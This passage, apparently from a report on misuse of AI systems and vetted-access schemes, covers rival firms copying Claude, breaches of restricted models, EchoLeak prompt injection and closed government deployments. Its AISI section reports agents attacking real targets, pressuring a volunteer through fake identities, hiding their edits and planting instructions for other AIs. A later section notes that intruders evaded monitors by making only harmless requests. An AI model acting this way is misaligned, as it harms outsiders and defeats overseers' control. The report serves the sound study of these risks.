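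This kind of misuse is almost impossible to detect from a single conversation. A rival developer and a café owner might both ask Claude to set up a cash-flow spreadsheet for a café and explain each step. The violation lies in what the customer does with the answer, so the provider has to look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic based its accusations on IP addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

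The campaigns also depended on a supply of accounts. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests a well-organised effort to keep up with the best version on sale.

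The three companies did not immediately respond to news organisations' requests for comment. Anthropic has only summarised the evidence for its allegation. Some critics had little sympathy because AI companies, including Anthropic, had trained their own models on other people's writing without permission. Anthropic can count the exchanges, but it cannot see how much they improved a competitor's model.

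The practice continued after the bans. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the fraudulent accounts it reported for May to July 2026 numbered about a seventh of those in its February allegation but produced more than nine times as many exchanges.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who did it | Motive | Skill needed | Who could see it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | A crowd of Twitter users | Amusement and attention | Almost none | Everyone on Twitter | Racist and sexist posts; embarrassment for Microsoft |
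| Grok | Large numbers of X users | Sexual interest, humiliation, joining in | Almost none | Everyone on X, but little of what people made on the website and app | Sexualised images of real people, including children |
| GTG-1002 | A state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Espionage | High | Anthropic and, after its warnings, the targets | A few intrusions; the losses are not public |
| Copying of Claude | Three rival companies, according to Anthropic | A better model of their own | Considerable organisation | Anthropic and some other companies | Commercial loss to Anthropic; possibly copies with weaker safeguards |

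Vetting users would have affected these cases differently. The people who tormented Tay would have been very unlikely to apply for approval just to insult a chatbot. Vetting would also have kept out most of the people who asked Grok for images, since even an $8 charge seems to have stopped about four-fifths of the activity. An intelligence service would have had a reason to steal an approved customer's credentials. A company that wanted to copy the model would have found it much harder to open 24,000 accounts, though it might have needed only a few approved customers willing to resell their access.

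The spies were the most skilled of these users, but the people who asked Grok to undress strangers needed no skill and produced by far the most identifiable victims. Keeping experts out therefore can't be the only reason to restrict a system. In Grok's case, refusing the requests would also have protected the victims, without excluding any users.

Outsiders could count Grok's images only because the account posted them publicly. The same requests in a private app leave no public trace. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images, had found that people used Grok's app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. The charity could not have estimated from such finds how many more images there were. Journalists are also more likely to hear about misuse that offends or frightens people than about less alarming misuse, such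 as fake café reviews.

The public knows about GTG-1002 and the copying of Claude because Anthropic chose to disclose them. A provider that publishes no such cases may have less misuse, worse detection or more caution about legal risk, and outsiders can't tell which. The cases also don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic did not give Claude's total traffic, so sixteen million exchanges could be a large or a tiny share of it. Anthropic had long supported tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China and cited the copying as a reason for them, which gave it an added reason to publicise that case.

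## Reported breaches of systems open only to vetted users

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each began to give approved users more help with computer security than the public gets. Both companies check who the user is because the same help can serve defenders and attackers, but these checks can fail. Outsiders reportedly got into Anthropic's restricted model on the day the company announced it, and criminals had already used stolen credentials to enter Microsoft's AI service, posing as customers.

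### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. The company claimed the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison quoted the company's reasoning at the time, which was that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to using them safely, and that the software industry needed time to prepare.

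Anthropic gave the model to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the members were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use.

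An attack on any member's software could do enormous damage. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries and estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement did not list those requirements.

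Anthropic did not think it could safely offer the model to everyone. A general release would need safeguards that reliably prevented people from misusing the model's hacking abilities, and Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them. It relied instead on choosing who could use the model, so the model itself would have much weaker protections against an intruder.

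Anthropic's later rules give some idea of what it records, though the rules in April may have been different. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a November 2026 product page for a successor to Mythos Preview, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor them for safety. For organisations that don't want Anthropic to hold copies, it is also preparing a system that would check prompts and answers automatically while they stay in the customer's own storage.

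### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began piloting its Trusted Access for Cyber programme two months before Glasswing. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company acknowledged that its precautions had obstructed honest security work, and it decided to ask for evidence about the person making the request.

A hospital's security engineer who wants to join as an individual must be at least 18 and have a paid account. She must also set up at least two secure ways of signing in, one of them a small physical key that she plugs into her computer or taps on her phone. OpenAI disables her password and the sign-in codes it would otherwise send by email or text message, so a criminal who tricks her into entering details on a fake website gets nothing he can use to sign in.

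Next, the verification company Persona checks the applicant's government identity document, and OpenAI considers other evidence, such as the security of her device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also considers what she plans to do, and may still turn her down after she passes the identity check. It gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to get a physical key, a month later than it had first announced.

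The hospital could instead apply through the process described in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The hospital fills in a form, Persona verifies that it is a real business, and OpenAI decides whether it is suitable. The hospital's administrator then chooses which employees and projects get the extra access, which is off by default. For its strongest security model, OpenAI by default accepts requests from a customer's software only from internet addresses the customer has listed in advance, so a stolen access key should not work from a stranger's computer.

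OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access. In August the company split it into two tiers, Blue and Red, and announced plans for stronger measures to keep out unauthorised users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). The table shows how the tiers differed in November.

| Level | Who can have it | What changes | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
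| Standard | Any customer | Nothing | Reviewing and repairing code |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from some general models, but not from the most capable ones | Analysing malicious software, investigating incidents, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations with separate approval, and a few individuals by exception | Fewer refusals from the most capable general models too, and access to specialised security models | Authorised attacks on systems in order to test them |

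OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how an earlier version of these levels differed. If the engineer asked for code demonstrating a published flaw, to confirm that a patch worked, the standard model would refuse to write it. The same model with trusted access would write the code but refuse to try it on a live server, and the specialised model would do both. The company's safeguards were still supposed to block credential theft and attacks on other people's systems.

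The specialised model was not meant to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI had mainly trained it to be more willing.

OpenAI most wants to monitor its permissive models. Its classifiers look for suspicious activity, and some business customers have a "zero data retention" arrangement under which it does not keep their prompts and answers. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that the company might restrict such arrangements for permissive models, especially when customers came through another firm's platform and OpenAI could see less about who they were and what they wanted.

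Member organisations also accept an unusually strict contract with OpenAI, which forbids them to share or resell their access and requires them to report suspected misuse immediately. They are responsible for everything anyone does with their approved credentials, and OpenAI's usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. A hospital, for example, therefore has a strong financial reason to protect its logins. OpenAI does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

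### A small consortium or many verified defenders

A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI argued for admitting far more people and planned to expand its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It said that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that clear criteria and automated identity checks would be fairer than a company's own choices. It also pointed out that attackers were already experimenting with existing models, so defenders could not wait.

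This argument is strongest for small organisations. Anthropic's launch partners include some of the world's richest companies, which already employ large security teams. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) notes that many organisations have nobody on duty when a flaw becomes public on a Friday night. The hospital in the example would probably not have been among Anthropic's first 50 members, but criminals might well attack it.

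Anthropic could reply that a small hospital benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs software the hospital runs. Starting with the most widely used software protects many people while giving few access to the model. Anthropic reported that by June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the slowest part of the work had become confirming, reporting and repairing them. If so, thousands of additional people looking for flaws might mostly add to the backlog. But no launch partner will be looking for flaws in software that only the hospital uses.

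OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed less about access than their announcements suggest. OpenAI argued for wide access partly because it was confident in its current models' safeguards, and it initially limited its more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. Five companies, including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, were both Glasswing launch partners and among the first organisations OpenAI named. By November, Anthropic was also taking applications from security teams for its latest Mythos model.

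Access limited to a few organisations can still include many people. If each of Glasswing's first 50 members had let in 40 employees, the leak rate assumed earlier in this report would give a 63% chance of at least one leak within a year. OpenAI had more separate members to check, but its physical keys should make each person's account harder to steal. The keys don't prevent an approved user from letting a friend use her computer.

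### The Discord group that reached Mythos Preview

Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. They were the first known intruders, and they did not come through any of Glasswing's members. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises Bloomberg's report, one of them was an Anthropic contractor, and the group used this person's credentials.

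They also needed to know where to find the model, and a data leak at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, helped them. According to Bloomberg, as retold in Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the leak showed how Anthropic had named earlier models, and the group used this to guess the new model's online location. The hackers who breached Mercor had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used and that other hackers had compromised.

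Anthropic could have vetted every Glasswing member perfectly and still had this breach, because the group relied on a contractor's login and another firm's leaked data.

The group reportedly used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and did not attempt any cyberattacks. Any popular chatbot can build a simple website, so the group presumably wanted to try a model that almost nobody else could use. Inie and colleagues found a similar curiosity among people who jailbreak public chatbots. But those people enjoyed getting a model to do what it was supposed to refuse, while the Discord group was using a model it was not allowed to access. The group apparently did not need a jailbreak because it asked for nothing the model would refuse.

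The group also had a practical reason to ask for websites. According to Tom's Hardware, they avoided questions about cybersecurity so that Anthropic would not notice them. A monitor that looks for dangerous requests will probably miss an unauthorised person who makes ordinary ones. To catch that person, the operator has to notice something about the login, such as an unfamiliar device or a contractor using a model he does not need for his job.

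Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating and had so far found no sign that the access extended beyond the outside contractor's systems or that anyone had compromised Anthropic's own. The description of what the group did with the model comes from Bloomberg's reporting. So does the more serious claim, which The Decoder attributes to Bloomberg's source, that the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models. Neither the description nor the claim is certain, because someone who has broken into a restricted system has reason to exaggerate the feat and play down the harm.

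Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone copied the model, so Anthropic could presumably end the group's access by cancelling the credentials.

### Storm-2139 and the resale of stolen keys

Outsiders can also get in by posing as a legitimate customer. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it had sued ten unidentified people, accusing them of using stolen customer access keys to abuse its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. An access key is a string of characters that a company's software sends with each request to show that the company has an account. The following month Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and called the wider network Storm-2139.

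According to Microsoft, the group collected credentials that customers had left publicly exposed, then sold access. Microsoft sorted the network's members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. After a court order let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, some members tried to blame each other and others published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers.

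This service admitted a much broader range of businesses than Glasswing did, so the case is not evidence that criminals can easily enter a small consortium. It does show that people will steal and trade business access to get sexual content, also the subject of most flagged messages in WildChat. Storm-2139's customers used a criminal service to get images that a provider had refused to make.

A stolen key did not remove all of the safeguards, so the group also had to sell its customers a way around them. The key did hide who was making the requests, which would have appeared in Microsoft's records under the name of the company that owned the key. If Microsoft closed that company's account, the sellers could switch to another stolen key. Bans are therefore much less effective against resellers than against a person who uses his own name and payment card.

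The precautions that OpenAI later adopted for its strongest security model would probably have stopped much of this. A key copied from a public web page is of little use if the provider accepts it only from the customer's own network. That restriction might not have stopped the Discord group, whose access reportedly came through a contractor's own environment.

### Why these cases cannot give a breach rate

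These cases show two ways outsiders can get past the controls on a restricted system, but they can't show how often it happens. Even if the Discord group were the only intruders in Glasswing's first six months, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average would be about 0.03 to 5.6 breaches every six months, assuming that breaches happen independently and all of them are discovered.

Some breaches probably go unreported. The public learned about the Discord group because a source talked to Bloomberg, and about Storm-2139 because Microsoft chose to sue. An intelligence service with a stolen login would not tell a journalist, and might make only the kinds of requests the login's owner would make. The known cases are therefore likely to involve people who were talkative, careless or part of a large group, and may offer little evidence about the most capable attackers.

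Providers sometimes report a fault without explaining its consequences. In November 2026, OpenAI acknowledged on a help page that there had been a technical error in the verification process for individual Daybreak Blue members. The company apologised, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It did not say how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to someone who should have failed the check. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the error was a minor inconvenience to honest members or gave strangers a way in.

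Counting incidents also cannot show how these breaches compare with jailbreaks of public chatbots. Anthropic has published the approximate number of organisations in Glasswing but not the number of people in them, and someone with a stolen login can build one harmless website or launch thousands of attacks.

### Vetted testers and a model that attacked outsiders

All of these precautions assume that the danger comes from the user. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a model could cause trouble even when the user was an authorised government safety tester. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

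Some agents began to act against real people and organisations. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure a project volunteer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. Agents also planted instructions where they expected other AI systems to read them, which is a form of indirect prompt injection.

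AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it considered several attempts close calls that failed because a person was alert.

Nine runs out of 43 is about 21%, but that figure can't predict how often Mythos 5 would behave like this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, since one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed. AISI is still unsure when, or how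 far, the agents understood that their targets were real.

Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reported in October that Anthropic considered Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test severe, with both overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic had already investigated four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In simulations based partly on those incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the rates may not apply to real systems.

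AISI's incident was worse than the other four incidents in that AISI observed attempts by a model to coordinate with other agents and to hide what it had done. Anthropic found no attempt at either in the other four.

These findings complicate the case for lifting safeguards for trusted users. A classifier can block an attack whether the user requested it or the model started it unprompted. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a version it built for the public, would have blocked the three earlier incidents it had studied in depth. A trusted-access customer who has such a classifier turned off loses its protection against attacks the model starts unprompted, even if the customer is honest.

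Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But some vetted customers want these models for authorised attacks. AISI's remedies were to restrict which parts of the internet an agent can reach and to monitor each test while it runs. A company that uses a restricted model to test its own network would need similar controls, which identity checks on its staff cannot provide.

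## Closed systems in government, defence and business

In the trusted-access schemes, the provider still runs the model and can usually monitor how customers use it. Governments and large companies often want more separation from the provider. They put an assistant behind their own login, sometimes on a network the provider cannot reach, and connect it to information that no public chatbot would hold. An attacker may then be more interested in the organisation's secrets than in forbidden answers.

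### Who uses them

GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's platform for commercial chatbots, has as many users as some public services. The department opened it in December 2025 to about 3 million soldiers and civilians. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, counted 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). The total had reached 1.7 million by the end of August, when the department announced that versions of ChatGPT and Grok would join Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). In September an official claimed more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

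Officials may not have counted users the same way each time. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform as used by 3 million people, the size of the whole workforce. By May, 1.3 million users had sent 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts each since the launch, so many people seem to use it lightly.

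Staff may enter sensitive government information into ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, but not classified information. Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security agencies, can run on top secret networks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Anthropic announced the models in June 2025 and limited them to people who work in classified environments. The company needed a top secret clearance to support classified projects, and the vetting took 18 months. The number of Claude Gov users does not seem to be public. By May 2026 the Pentagon was expanding agreements with eight suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put models on classified networks, according to AI Brief's *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026), a news summary.

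Businesses have similar assistants for their own staff. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Outlook, Teams and other office software, and only employees who have signed in can use it. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research, would offer Claude to over 10,000 scientists and other staff.

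### How the safeguards differ

The most detailed public account of Claude Gov's safeguards comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Defense Department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) includes a table comparing the Claude Gov models with the commercial version of Claude, and neither side disputed the facts in it.

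| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene |
| What Anthropic can see | Signs of misuse, depending on the customer's arrangement | Neither the prompts nor the risk scores |
| Usage policy in January 2026 | The standard restrictions | Allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection; banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
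| Enforcement | Blocks, warnings and closed accounts | The contract alone |

The models also behave differently. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) says that these models "refuse less" when they handle classified information. Declining to discuss a secret document is sensible for a public chatbot, but it would make the model nearly useless to an intelligence analyst.

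In a closed system, what counts as prohibited depends on an agreement between the supplier and an authorised customer. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to let the agency use the model in a way that suited its mission. The agency could ask the supplier to change the rules, whereas a member of the public facing the same refusals could have rephrased the request or looked for a jailbreak.

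The bans that remain are hard to enforce. If an analyst used Claude Gov for something the policy forbids, Anthropic would not see it and could not stop it unless the model happened to refuse. The customer would have to notice the breach, and might not consider it one.

### What closing a system removes

Outsiders cannot type prompts to these systems, so anonymous probing largely disappears. Users sign in at work and could lose their job or clearance for misuse. Some probably still experiment, as invited users did with GOV.UK Chat. At the rates assumed earlier for a public chatbot, GenAI.mil's 2 million weekly users would include 200 probers, who would succeed about once a year, compared with more than 600 times a year for ChatGPT.

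Shared jailbreaks also matter less. A stranger who finds one on Reddit can't use it on a closed system, and an employee needs one less if the model already answers her work questions. But GenAI.mil offers versions of public chatbots, so outsiders can still search the public versions for weaknesses that both share.

Fixes can also be slow to reach closed networks. A Claude Gov model does not change once it is in use. To fix a flaw, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before anyone relies on it. An analyst who found a jailbreak and told no one could keep using it for as long as the old model stayed in service.

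### Insiders, misplaced secrets and suppliers

A stolen login to a closed assistant may be more useful for the information stored in it than for the model's capabilities. GenAI.mil keeps chat histories and lets staff upload files, so a thief could read both. At the leak rate assumed earlier, 2 million users would lose about 1,000 logins a year.

An AI assistant can make an insider's existing access more dangerous. Garrett Lee, who sells Broadcom's security products to governments, gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A military organisation lets an AI system read maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records and deployment plans, all properly protected. Someone asks which units will have trouble over the next 60 days, and the system combines the four sources into an assessment of the organisation's weaknesses.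 No document contained that assessment, so access rules written for individual documents don't cover it. An insider could have produced it by hand, but that would have taken more time and expertise.

Honest employees can leak information by putting it into the wrong system. The same article reports that human resources staff at a hospitality company uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI assistant. The account comes from Brandon Dixon, whose company sells security software, and he did not name the employer. Secrets could still plausibly leak this way, because a familiar app can gain an AI feature without staff installing anything.

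A good in-house assistant should reduce this kind of leak, since staff have less reason to use a public one. However, someone who pastes a classified report into GenAI.mil has still moved it to a platform that is not approved for secrets, even though all its users work for the same department. Staff may also struggle to recognise the approved tool. When GenAI.mil appeared as a pop-up on office computers, a senior army official and colleagues wondered whether hackers had put it there.

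Suppliers are a further risk, because a developer, or someone who had infiltrated one, could in principle train a model to behave normally until it encountered a particular trigger. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, but a test can miss rare behaviour, as Jones and colleagues warned. In the lawsuit, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings the customer cannot inspect.

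An attacker could also tamper with the data. In Lee's example, anyone who falsified the maintenance records could make a healthy unit look unready, or hide a real problem, without touching the model or bypassing its safeguards.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they later called EchoLeak. An outsider with no account could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about her work, and Copilot consulted that email, Copilot could send the attacker confidential information from her messages and files. She did not have to click on anything and would have seen little sign of a problem.

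Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). The public learned of it on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

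Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to take data from a deployed AI product. The only known use was a demonstration by researchers, which showed that the attack was possible. Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had exploited it against customers.

The attacker never signed in to Copilot, so its login did not fail. The weakness was that Copilot read text from outsiders while it had the same access to company files as the employee it was helping. Restricting who can use an assistant does not stop outsiders' text from reaching it, and a more useful assistant reads more of that text. An organisation can stop its assistant from using outside email, but then the assistant cannot help with much of an employee's correspondence.

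Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which is available to the public. The flaw arose when a user had connected the feature to Gmail, and OpenAI fixed it in August 2025. Stolen information could be sent from OpenAI's servers, so an employer that monitored only its own computers might not detect the theft. In both cases the attacker wanted a particular person's data, and it made little difference whether the public could also use the chatbot.

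GenAI.mil can read uploaded files and search the web, which gives outsiders a similar opening. A classified network has no link to the internet, so stolen information would be much harder to send out. But intelligence analysts spend much of their time on text that adversaries wrote, and an instruction planted in an intercepted document could still distort the summary that an analyst passes to a commander.

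### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

The most prominent conflict over a closed AI system arose when the supplier refused the customer's request to lift its restrictions, and it involved no jailbreak.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

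Hegseth held that the law limits what the military may do, and that a private company should have no veto over lawful operations. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. He also objected that, in a December meeting, Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the department called for permission when it needed them. Having to call a supplier during an operation would give a commander good reason to choose another one.

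Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet be used in them safely, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

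On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or to use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

The table is based on the court records and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports both early rulings.

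| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company |
| 3–4 March | The department formalised the designation, relying on two separate laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C. |
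| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, made an early ruling for Anthropic |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case |
| 27 August | Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism |
| 25 September | The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case |
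| 18 November | The government urged them to refuse |

The two courts disagreed about how much control a supplier keeps over a model after delivering it. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down Claude Gov once the department was using it, and the government no longer claimed otherwise. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved these refusals.

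The laws differ too. The appeals court held that its statute covers a supplier that might "manipulate" a product, even without malicious intent. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that this stretches a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that cites Reuters. The law firm similarly asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills would also count as a risk.

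As of 20 November, the latest legal step was the government's response opposing Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The surviving designation remains in force, so some contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop if the department tells them to. On 20 November Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader list than the two restrictions in the court record. He also said that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", though the same article reports that the military had used it in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

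Whatever the courts decide, Anthropic's refusal limits only what the department can do with Claude. The department has other suppliers, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that none of them had raised the same concerns.

### Who reads the traffic

Providers detect much misuse by reviewing what customers type, but many customers with the most sensitive work don't want their text reviewed. A bank may hold information that could move share prices, and a law firm holds its clients' secrets. Such customers often ask for zero data retention, which means the provider can check each exchange only as it happens.

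Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company found this inadequate. A skilled attacker can spread an operation over many sessions and accounts so that no single exchange looks suspicious. Stolen logins are also hard to detect without a record of the real owner's normal behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic therefore began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, starting with its Fable 5 model. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use the model on those terms.

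In September Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Conversations can stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic's automated system examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. It sends any warnings to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

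This arrangement should work well when the customer is the victim, for instance when a thief is using an employee's login, but it is weaker when the customer or its own staff are responsible for the misuse. A company that was secretly copying Claude would receive the warnings about its own behaviour, and so would a dishonest member of a bank's security team. Copying campaigns that use thousands of accounts also become harder to spot if each customer keeps its own records.

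OpenAI has been testing a rival design, Private Safety Processing, which would send the company a narrow safety signal without revealing the prompts or answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The signal would alert OpenAI to a problem, but the company might need the customer's help to find out what it was.

Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from the autumn. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. By Anthropic's own reasoning, it is less able to detect slow, scattered attacks through those accounts.

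Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm's own security staff will now have to handle the alerts. With the monitor assumed earlier, an organisation the size of GenAI.mil would get about 2,200 alerts a week, of which about 2,000 would be false. Reviewing them all would take nine full-time staff.

Organisations don't always fill such posts. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to a government watchdog's findings reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The vacancies show that an organisation can expand its use of AI much faster than its oversight.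 Others may still monitor GenAI.mil, since this office is not responsible for catching intruders.

### Why few incidents become public

Governments rarely publish incidents on classified systems, so incidents may be common even if reports are few. EchoLeak became public because an outside company could study a commercial product and Microsoft publishes records of serious flaws. Outsiders cannot test a chatbot on a classified network, and an official who finds a flaw there may break the law by describing it.

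The few details that emerge are hard to check. In June 2026 an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. The official was the only source for the account and did not say that the model had exploited any of the weaknesses. Constantin (2026) stressed in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that intelligence agencies were testing their own defences and that nobody had claimed an outside breach.

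The public learned even the basic facts about Claude Gov's monitoring largely because Anthropic and the government went to court. Those facts include what the monitor records, but not how often it has given prompts high risk scores or whether anyone in the department looked into them.

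## The same model released to the public and to vetted users

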